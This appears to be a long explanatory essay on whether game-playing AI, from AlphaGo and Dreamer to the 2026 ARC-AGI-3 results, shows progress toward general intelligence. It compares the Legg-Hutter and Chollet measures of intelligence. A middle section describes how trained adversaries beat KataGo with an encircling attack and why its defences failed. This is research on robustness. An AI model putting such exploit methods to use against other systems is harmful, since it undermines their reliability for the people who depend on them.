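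These imagined sequences are only about 15 steps long, which is less than a second of *Minecraft*. To account for anything later, Dreamer estimates how well things will go from there, much as AlphaGo uses its value function where the search tree ends. Dreamer uses its model to train a policy and doesn't look ahead while it plays, so its planning happens almost entirely in training.

The *Minecraft* reward was sparse, but the researchers had rewarded steps on the way to the diamond. In each game, Dreamer received one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to the diamond. Someone who had never heard of an iron pickaxe could work toward the diamond by noticing what earned a point. If only the diamond had counted, Dreamer would have faced a problem like the two-button lock, but with a far longer combination.

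Hafner's team also made blocks break faster, because a program that picks actions partly at random would hardly ever hold a button down for hundreds of steps, and they reduced crafting to single commands. Besides a small image, the program received an exact count of its possessions. Training took nine days on one graphics processor and 100 million steps, or 58 days of play at the game's 20 steps a second. (The paper puts it at about 100 days.)

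Dreamer found a diamond at least once in every training run. No earlier program had found one without human examples or a specially designed series of lessons. But by the end of training, it was finding a diamond in only 0.4% of games, or one in 250, according to the 2023 version of the paper by Hafner and colleagues. Since a game can last half an hour, that could be up to 125 hours of play per diamond.

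#### Learning without practice in the game

A robot can't safely practise for 58 days by trying things at random. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore allowed their new program, Dreamer 4, to learn only from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing *Minecraft*. It learned a model of the game from the recordings, imitated the players, and then improved by trial and error inside the model. It entered the real game only when they tested it.

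In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, made an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Imagined practice helped most with the hardest items. Dreamer 4 used an ordinary mouse and keyboard interface and had twice as long per game, so its 0.7% is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.4%. It also followed a fixed list of intermediate tasks that the researchers had written.

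To test the model itself, the team asked a person to play inside it as if it were the real game. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with five in the best rival model. But the model retained only the last 9.6 seconds, so a player who left a house for a minute might return to find a different one. That would be a serious problem for a plan that lasts 20 minutes.

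### What the games show together

These programs show that high-level play doesn't require rules written in advance, a full view of the game, a short game or a small set of moves, so several simple explanations of AlphaGo's success are wrong. Someone who dismissed AlphaGo in 2016 because real situations involve hidden information should have expected AlphaStar and OpenAI Five to fail.

There is weaker evidence that game-playing methods can cope with losing all these advantages at once. OpenAI Five handled long games and a hidden map, but it used clean data instead of pixels, which DQN had already learned from. AlphaStar and Dreamer 4 both returned to learning from human recordings. Researchers had good practical reasons for these choices, but the choices make it hard to tell how the same methods would do at a task with none of Go's conveniences.

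When a game lacked one of these properties, systems usually needed more experience to learn it. Forty-seven years of play per Atari game and perhaps 32,000 years of *Dota 2* are far more than any person needs. But such figures have fallen quickly, as Agent57's successor showed, so they are poor evidence of a permanent limit.

OpenAI Five and Dreamer also acted without the search that AlphaGo used to plan, so their success is better evidence for reinforcement learning than for combining learning with search. It is still relevant to planning in a broader sense, because Dreamer trained on the predicted consequences of its actions and OpenAI Five learned to prepare for events minutes away.

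Every experiment kept two of the features that make Go easier than the world. One is that a computer can judge success automatically. Even Dreamer 4, which never practised in the real game, learned what counts as success from events the game had logged in its recordings. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later gave automatic checking as one reason for AI's dramatic progress in fields such as programming. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, much as it can check who won at Go.

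Games also allow unlimited practice. DQN, AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the first Dreamer could fail as often as necessary and start again, using only more computing time. Dreamer 4 comes closest to an exception, but instead of practicing in the game, it practiced in a copy that it had learned from months of other people's play. Someone planning the evacuation of a hospital has no such copy and may get only one attempt, and people may still disagree afterwards about how well it went.

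## Skill at a game and general intelligence

A program that can practise without limit may become very good at a game without being good at learning. The definition of general intelligence used so far covers both learning and performing well, but leaves open how much each should count. Two well-known attempts at an exact definition weight the two differently.

### Reward across all environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter condensed many experts' definitions into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula:

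Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far, including a person pressing keys.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game is an environment, and the opponent is part of it.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
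- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.

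The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence. The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

Planning raises an agent's score because even some very simple environments reward it. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward each turn, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn. Climbing and sliding earns over five times as much as resting for both turns, but an agent that considers only the next reward will never climb.

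Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it earns a high reward at chess, which has a tiny weight, and almost none in any other environment. They rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, since that program can exploit easy patterns in many environments.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness looked for a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The weights are more controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the formula. The choice of weights matters because running an office takes a very long description, so it counts for almost nothing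 under the current ones.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks it is a mistake to score all intelligence on one absolute scale. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but nobody is fit for the surface of Venus. He would therefore choose a range of tasks first, such as those people can learn, and measure how efficiently a system acquires skill at them:

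I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)].

- θ is the level of skill that counts as success at the task, and ω is how much that success is worth.
- C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers all such courses.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of a good solution that the system could not get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles all the training situations perfectly.
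- P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution already present in the system before training.
- E is experience, the relevant new information received in training, measured against the length of the solution. If a slow learner needs the same lesson ten times, it can count up to ten times.

A system scores well if it needs little prior knowledge and practice to learn tasks that require a lot of generalisation. Like Υ, this formula relies on shortest programs, so researchers can only approximate it.

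Chollet applies the formula to the learning process, not its product. In a program like AlphaZero, the training algorithm is the "intelligent system" and the finished Go network is only a "skill program". He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

His main argument is that developers can make a program skilled either by writing their own knowledge into it or by giving it unlimited practice. He imagines a program with a table that stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations. In a new situation, the program uses the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, it could master any video game while generalising only to situations very close to those in the table.

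This argument proves that skill can come from practice alone, but not that AlphaGo's skill did. Even AlphaGo Zero's training covered only a tiny fraction of Go's positions, so its network had to generalise well beyond the positions it was trained on. Experiments are needed to measure how far it generalised.

Someone could also reject the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. A machine that needed a thousand years of simulated practice to become a good surgeon would score badly on Chollet's measure, but hospitals might still want it. Chollet presents his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only valid one.

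### A person and a program learn Go

Suppose a person reaches the level of a decent club player after 300 games of Go, and a program reaches the same level after two million games against itself. Then the rules change so that the first player to capture a stone wins. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The person sees at once that territory no longer matters but that her practice at capturing stones still helps. The program's search can use the new rule immediately, so it will find a capture a few moves away. But its value function still predicts who would win under the old rules, and its policy still favors moves that were good for surrounding territory. The program needs more self-play to correct both.

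Legg and Hutter's measure gives almost no weight to either game. If the shortest description of Go and the opponent takes 1,000 bits, perfect play adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to a score, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. If the new rule adds 20 bits, the changed game counts for about a millionth as much. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on simple environments unrelated to Go. The person should score far higher in these because she can spot and exploit easy patterns, while the trained program can do very little. Legg and Hutter are less sure how people would compare with other learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

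Chollet's measure depends directly on the amount of practice. The last column below is for a single course of training and leaves out the value of the skill, which is the same for both players.

| Learner and game | Games needed | Generalisation difficulty (GD) | Prior knowledge (P) | Experience (E) | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, Go | 300 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Program, Go | 2,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
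| Person, changed game | 20 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Program, changed game | 200,000 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.01 |

The program's generalisation difficulty is lower because its practice covers more of the game. The person learns the changed game in an evening, but her score falls because she already knew most of what she needed.

The two measures also treat prior training differently. If a company trained a separate network for each of a million simple environments and put them in one box, the box could get a high Υ without learning anything new. Under Chollet's formula, that training would count as prior knowledge, so the box would score low.

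Legg and Hutter wrote that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human help. AlphaZero's training algorithm falls between the two because it would need only the new rules and another training run.

### The encircling attack on KataGo

If a Go program has generalised only to positions like those in its practice games, an opponent might beat it by creating unusual positions. Chollet cited OpenAI Five's defeats by members of the public as an example of such brittleness. Those defeats were rare, but researchers later found much stronger evidence in Go.

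Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and searches much as AlphaZero does. The team trained an opponent, called an adversary, by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary could use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

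The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. The team blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, which exploited a real weakness in KataGo's play.

The second adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a large ring, which the adversary gradually surrounds from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, but plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

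The adversary won all 1,048 of its test games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3% of the time. At ten million simulations, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. More planning helped KataGo, but it could not make up for how badly the network misjudged the positions the search reached.

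The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose even to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

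Other people have used the attack against several other leading Go programs, so the weakness is not an accident of KataGo's training run.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions in which the attack was under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. Wang's team then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

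In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

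| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Encircling | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Encircling | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Encircling | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Encircling | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Encircling | 65,536 | 42% |
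| Transformer program | Encircling | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against new adversaries, although the first two made attacks harder. Training a program to resist one fixed attack took little compute, but small changes to the ring or the stones inside it, which make little difference to a human defender, were enough to beat the program again.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, using a network that mixes the two designs. On 24 games supplied by Wang's team, it reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But Ju and Wu's team did not train a new adversary against it, the test the earlier defences failed.

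### Whether KataGo understands Go

A beginner who knows that surrounded stones come off the board can see that the ring of stones is in danger, but KataGo misses it. KataGo handles captures extremely well in ordinary games, or it could not beat professionals, so this mistake doesn't show that it has no understanding of capture.

KataGo's developer gave a more specific explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on defences. Go contains an enormous number of different races in which two groups try to capture each other. Self-play explores the usual ones well, but it rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from other races doesn't carry over well enough to rings. This fits Chollet's picture of a system that is excellent close to its training examples and unreliable further away.

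The "gift" attack is even closer to the example of the changed rule. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would then need to take one back, which the rules forbid because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo's network receives the repetition rule as an input, but when the developer changed the rule, he found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same. His best guess was that the rule matters so rarely that the network had not learned when it does.

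A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might have nearly the right concepts with one or two bugs, or it might have so many errors that someone could always train a new attack. Later results are closer to the second possibility, at least for rings, because nine rounds of correction still left exploitable variants. But nearly all the reliable attacks used rings, so there is much less evidence of widespread errors.

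People have blind spots too. Professionals misjudge some capturing races even after a lifetime of study, and commentators misjudged AlphaGo's move 37. Someone who could play a frozen copy of Lee Sedol millions of times, and consult its judgement before each move, might well find a strange strategy that beat him repeatedly, but nobody can make such a copy.

Tseng and colleagues propose a test that partly deals with this. A program fails if a person of ordinary skill could take over at the right moment and, without hindsight, consistently do much better. KataGo fails because amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time. But a human professional would fail the same test in reverse, since KataGo could take over at many points and do much better. Nobody would conclude from this that the professional doesn't understand Go.

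How a player responds to a known weakness is better evidence. A novice can learn the defence from a short explanation and apply it to rings of any shape. KataGo's training included such positions for more than a year, yet it still lost to new variants. So its concept of a group in danger is narrower than a person's, and it learns from corrections much less efficiently. These losses are weak evidence about its strength in ordinary games, or about programs that learn in other ways.

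### Many games instead of one

In general game playing, a program has to play games that its programmers did not know about when they wrote it. They therefore can't build in a strategy for each game or train the program on millions of practice games beforehand.

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber used this idea to make Legg and Hutter's measure practical. They proposed choosing games at random from those that a special language can describe, with simpler games more likely to be chosen. A game's complexity would depend on the length of its description and the time a computer needs to run it, both of which researchers can measure. The score would be the average reward over the chosen games.

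Each program would also have a fixed amount of time per game. It could practise for part of that time, with no penalty for losing, and choose when to start the games that count. A program that learns by trial and error might practise for most of the time, while one that reasons from the rules could start at once. The time limit partly addresses Chollet's objection, because a program could no longer gain skill through unlimited practice.

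Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, argues that video games are better than board games for research on general intelligence. In his view, chess and Go use only a narrow range of human thinking, whereas a *Super Mario Bros.* player has to react quickly, predict how enemies will move, and plan a route while weighing risk against reward. Other games require the player to follow a story or plan over a very long time. Video games also run quickly and cheaply. Togelius had first intended to work with robots, but each attempt at a task took minutes, learning took thousands of attempts, and the robots kept breaking down.

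Togelius also found that a contest based on a single video game can stop measuring intelligence. In a car-racing competition, the early winners used neural networks that had learned to keep the car on the track. Most of the best later entries steered with simple hand-written rules and used learning only to work out the shape of the track. The entries got better each year, but he thought the improvement had little to do with intelligence in general.

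The Atari games that DQN played are more varied, but developers know them in advance and can adjust their programs to suit them. Togelius and his colleagues therefore set up the General Video Game Playing Competition, in which each program plays ten games that only the organisers have seen. The organisers write the games in a simple language made for this, and Togelius hoped that software would eventually invent an endless supply of new ones.

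Success in this competition is better evidence of general ability than a win at Go. But all its games are two-dimensional arcade games of the kind popular in the early 1980s, so a programmer could prepare for the type without knowing the particular games. Chollet praised the competition for using unseen games but warned that new levels of a familiar game test very little. He wanted each task to be new to the programmers as well as to the program, and he built a set of grid puzzles called ARC on this principle. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games.

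## Unfamiliar games as a test of general planning

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games, each designed to differ from existing games and from the others in the set. The games come with no instructions or stated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released the set in March 2026.

These games require more than the planning AlphaGo did. AlphaGo had the rules and the goal from the start, and even MuZero learned its model over a huge number of practice games. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to find out what the actions do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win, all during a first attempt.

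### The games and the people who solved them

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, including conventions such as green for "go". Players need only knowledge that almost everyone has, for example that solid objects collide and that some things on the screen may be pursuing goals.

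Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows roughly how the game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To rule out lucky wins, the designers ran programs that pressed keys at random and generally rejected levels that these programs beat more than once in 10,000 tries.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test companies' models and the other 55 for a competition. The private games are harder, and most of their rules don't appear in the public ones.

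More than 450 members of the public tried candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They had no training, saw each game once and typically spent about seven minutes on it. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed every level.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that each game can be solved by at least some untrained people, although a typical person would fail many of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

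### How the scoring works

A model earns a score for each level it completes. At launch the rule was

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1.

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 0.01, or 1%. If the model takes 20 actions, it scores 25%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for trial and error. Thinking doesn't lower the score, because only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model does best by working out as much as it can before each move.

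The baseline comes from the people at the test centre. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. In April, ARC Prize changed it to the median player among those who completed the level, because one unusually lucky run could set an unfair standard. It also raised the maximum score for a level to 1.15, so that very efficient play on one level can make up for slightly wasteful play on another.

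Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first to 5 for the last and total 15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a model takes 10 actions on each of the first two levels, 20 on each of the next two, and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 32%. The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that completes only the first four levels can score at most 67%.

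The online critic momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning the designers chose their measure to get a striking result. The baseline does leave out everyone who got stuck. In the public game sp80, the median player finished two of the six levels, which would earn at most (1 + 2) / 21, or 14%. A score of 100% therefore means playing as efficiently as a typical successful player on every level of every game, which few people could do.

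The scoring rule can't explain the lowest AI scores, though. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that barely finished every level within that limit would score about 4%, so models that scored below 1% were failing to finish most levels.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

Every model that ARC Prize tested at launch scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 runs by these two models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, comparing each move with the reasoning behind it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the failures fell into three recurring patterns, which bad luck would not produce.

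On 9 July, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of OpenAI's next model, scored 7.8%. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the score scandalously bad compared with people's but scandalously good compared with other models'. He wrote that if the trend continued, models would master the test by the end of the year. Fifteen days later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. It solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. It also translated puzzles into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do.

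In early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and handles its memory. The model scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which lets it keep its earlier reasoning between moves.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on 17 November, and the foundation announced its results for the year on 4 December. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the 100% score was the first perfect one and depended on the adapter. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard harness.

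| Model | Date listed in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7%* |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

\* ARC Prize's table does not list the harness used for this score. The run presumably involved an adapter, because the score is so far above the model's standard score.

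GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's rules as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track the position and plan moves. These notes are a model of the environment in the sense used for MuZero, except that GPT-6 Astra built the model during a single game and in a form that people can partly read.

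OpenAI's models have a setting for how long they reason before acting. With the standard harness, raising it from medium to maximum effort increased GPT-6 Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also reduced the cost of the whole test from about $48,000 to about $26,000, because the model finished games in fewer moves. With the adapter, the setting made almost no difference, and scores from medium to maximum effort were all above 98%.

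Efficiency can be measured in money as well as in actions. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers around $130 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or less than $20 a game.

### The dispute over the harness

A model's score depends partly on what its harness carries forward from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's official test, every model received the same short prompt and no extra tools. Each model's written replies were carried forward, but the longer private reasoning behind them was not, so a model could lose its reasons for ruling out an option.

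OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a post from 29 July, argued that the official harness had badly understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available. The other, called compaction, summarised old material when it grew too long, whereas the official harness cut it off. The most vivid example was the public game cd82, in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game had also completed it.

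ARC Prize replied that it tests all models in the same way, without company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. The Decoder reported a disagreement about whether the comparison was fair, because ARC Prize might have tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude.

The technical report gives a more basic reason for a standard setup. A harness can contain its designers' ideas about how to solve the games, and the score then partly measures the designers' intelligence. The human testers had no preparation, so a generally intelligent machine should manage without it too. The danger is obvious for the public games, where a program could replay a person's winning moves. ARC Prize published a program that does this and scores 100%.

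#### The harness that scored 97.1% and 0%

ARC Prize concluded from an experiment that success with a purpose-built harness does not carry over to unseen games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model write code to search the record of its earlier moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness on a version of the game TR87, but failed completely without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Decoder described TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one.

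This conclusion looks too strong given the technical report's account. The researchers designed their harnesses around three other games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and had no access to the rest of the public set at the time. By that account, TR87 was also new to them, so the harness carried over to at least one new game. BP35 may just have been harder, since only two of the 14 people who tried it completed it, compared with six of the 12 who tried TR87.

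#### A harness that makes the model write down the rules

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a harness called Schema. The model first decides which parts of the picture are objects. It then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and plans by running the program before it makes a real move. If the game does something the program did not predict, the model corrects the program.

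Schema scored 99% on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 13% on these games in the official test. These scores are somewhat inflated because the team could study the public games beforehand, and it reran any game that scored below 80% with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. But the models were unchanged, so they already had much of the ability these games required in July, and they did far better when made to write down a model of each game and plan with it.

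Schema is also the system most similar to AlphaGo in these results, because it separates the model of the game from the planning. However, the language model has to infer the rules from its own moves.

#### Which score to use

ARC Prize decided in September to report scores with both the standard harness and the provider adapters, labelled as such. Like OpenAI's settings, the adapters preserve reasoning and compress long histories. They contain no information about the games, so the objection to hand-built harnesses does not apply to them. A person playing these games also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapter score is the better measure of whether a model can explore and plan in a new game.

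The standard score may still be useful for comparing models that have to rely on brief notes. The two scores rank models differently. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but Astra has the highest score overall. One likely reason is that Fable 5.2 writes more useful notes to itself, which is a different skill from planning.

### General planning or practice at this kind of game

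The private games were new to the models, but their format was public from March. A company could have created thousands of similar games and trained a model on them. The model would have learned what such games usually involve, such as pushing blocks or matching patterns, and might do well on the private games without planning much better elsewhere.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which used grids of digits that stood for colours. On one puzzle, the output of Google's Gemini 3 correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't mention colours or the name of the test. The model had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC material. ARC Prize also describes how a company could train for such tests deliberately, by having a model invent and solve puzzles, checking the answers automatically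 and training the model on the successful reasoning, millions of times over.

The Decoder article *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. Anthropic has not explained the gain. Reinforcement learning on similar puzzles could have rewarded the model for exploring and correcting itself, even if it never saw the private games.

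#### The Witness test

On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored about 20 times as much as Opus 4.8, which had scored 1.5%. If Opus 5 had become much better at unfamiliar games in general, it should have improved about as much on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Its improvement on Witness was far smaller, and its score of 43.4 was statistically level with those of Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

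In a puzzle built from common game mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It could not have learned them by exploring, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle. It did worse than the older Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, but he points out that Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used.

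This is the best evidence for the sceptical view, though there isn't much of it. A new model doing worse than an old one in a single game could be chance. People also recognise familiar mechanics, and anyone who has played a few video games will try pushing a block before anything stranger. Ning's results date from July, before GPT-6 Astra and the other models that came close to 100%.

Entrants in ARC Prize's own competition build systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The systems must run without an internet connection, so they cannot use the large commercial models. In a trial competition in the summer of 2025, the winner scored 12.6% on games it had not seen, mainly by learning which actions would change the picture. In 2026 the team Tufa Labs won with 72.6%. Because a specialised system can score that high, a high score is weaker evidence that general AI is near.

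#### Evidence for a broader ability

Practice on similar games cannot explain all of the gains. Claude Opus 4.6 was already available when ARC-AGI-3 came out, and only the few games in the 2025 preview had been public before then. Yet its score on TR87 rose from 0% to 97.1% once it could search its own history. OpenAI also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without further training. In both cases, the model already had abilities that it had not shown on the official test.

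The newest models have also become much better at work that looks nothing like a puzzle game. Faisal reports that ARC Prize connected its 2026 results with that year's breakthroughs in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. In the foundation's view, both depend on the ability to acquire goals, plan, remember and explore. Training a model only on grid games would not have made it good at mathematics. But a computer can check a formal proof, just as it can check who won a game of Go, so success in both areas still leaves open how well these models plan where nobody can check the result automatically.

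The evidence is consistent with both a rise in general ability and some practice at the genre. Their relative contributions probably vary by model. The gap between Opus 5's gains on the two tests suggests that practice mattered a good deal for that model.

#### Pokémon and chess

General models can also finish full-length commercial games. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, an adventure game in which the player trains a team of creatures and explores a large map over many hours. The company found it puzzling that the same model scored 7.8% on games that take most people a few minutes, and used this as part of its argument against the official harness.

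Prior knowledge is another explanation for some of the contrast. *FireRed* came out in 2004, and the internet is full of guides to it. A model that has read them knows the goal, the map and each opponent's weaknesses before it starts. It can also wander or lose battles without failing, whereas ARC-AGI-3 penalises every wasted move. Finishing *FireRed* shows that a model can pursue a goal through thousands of steps, which ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests, but it is weak evidence that the model could work out an unfamiliar game.

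The same problem affects chess even more. A language model is trained on the rules, centuries of advice and an enormous number of recorded games, so good play could come from any mixture of memory and planning. A version of chess with newly invented pieces would make it easier to tell the two apart.

#### Tests that would be harder to prepare for

Testing models on a much wider range of games can make preparation less useful. AI GameStore does this by adapting popular commercial games into short tests that both people and AI models can play. A model that has learned only the conventions of ARC-AGI-3 should do much worse on these tests than on ARC's private games, whereas getting better at exploring and planning in general should improve its results on both.

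A more demanding proposal uses games of Knightian uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known odds, such as a roll of the dice, from situations in which nobody can state the odds. In such a game, the rules might change halfway through without warning. A player would have to notice that its model of the game had stopped working and decide what to keep.

ARC Prize acknowledges that the games in ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed rules, respond the same way every time and end in a definite win, and that they do not capture how open-ended the real world is. It calls GPT-6 Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is AGI. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and will have tasks that a player can solve only by coming up with a new idea.

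## Where the methods of AlphaGo went after games

If AlphaGo's win was progress toward general AI, its methods should also have worked outside games. In his tenth-anniversary essay, Hassabis argues that they did. He writes that as soon as AlphaGo won in Seoul, he knew the technology was ready for scientific problems, and he traces several of DeepMind's later systems to AlphaGo.

Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, gives a different list in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026). She doubts that AlphaFold, AlphaEvolve or the program-writing system AlphaCode inherited AlphaGo's ideas, despite their names. She includes several systems that Hassabis leaves out.

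| System | Task | Who counts it as an heir |
|---|---|---|
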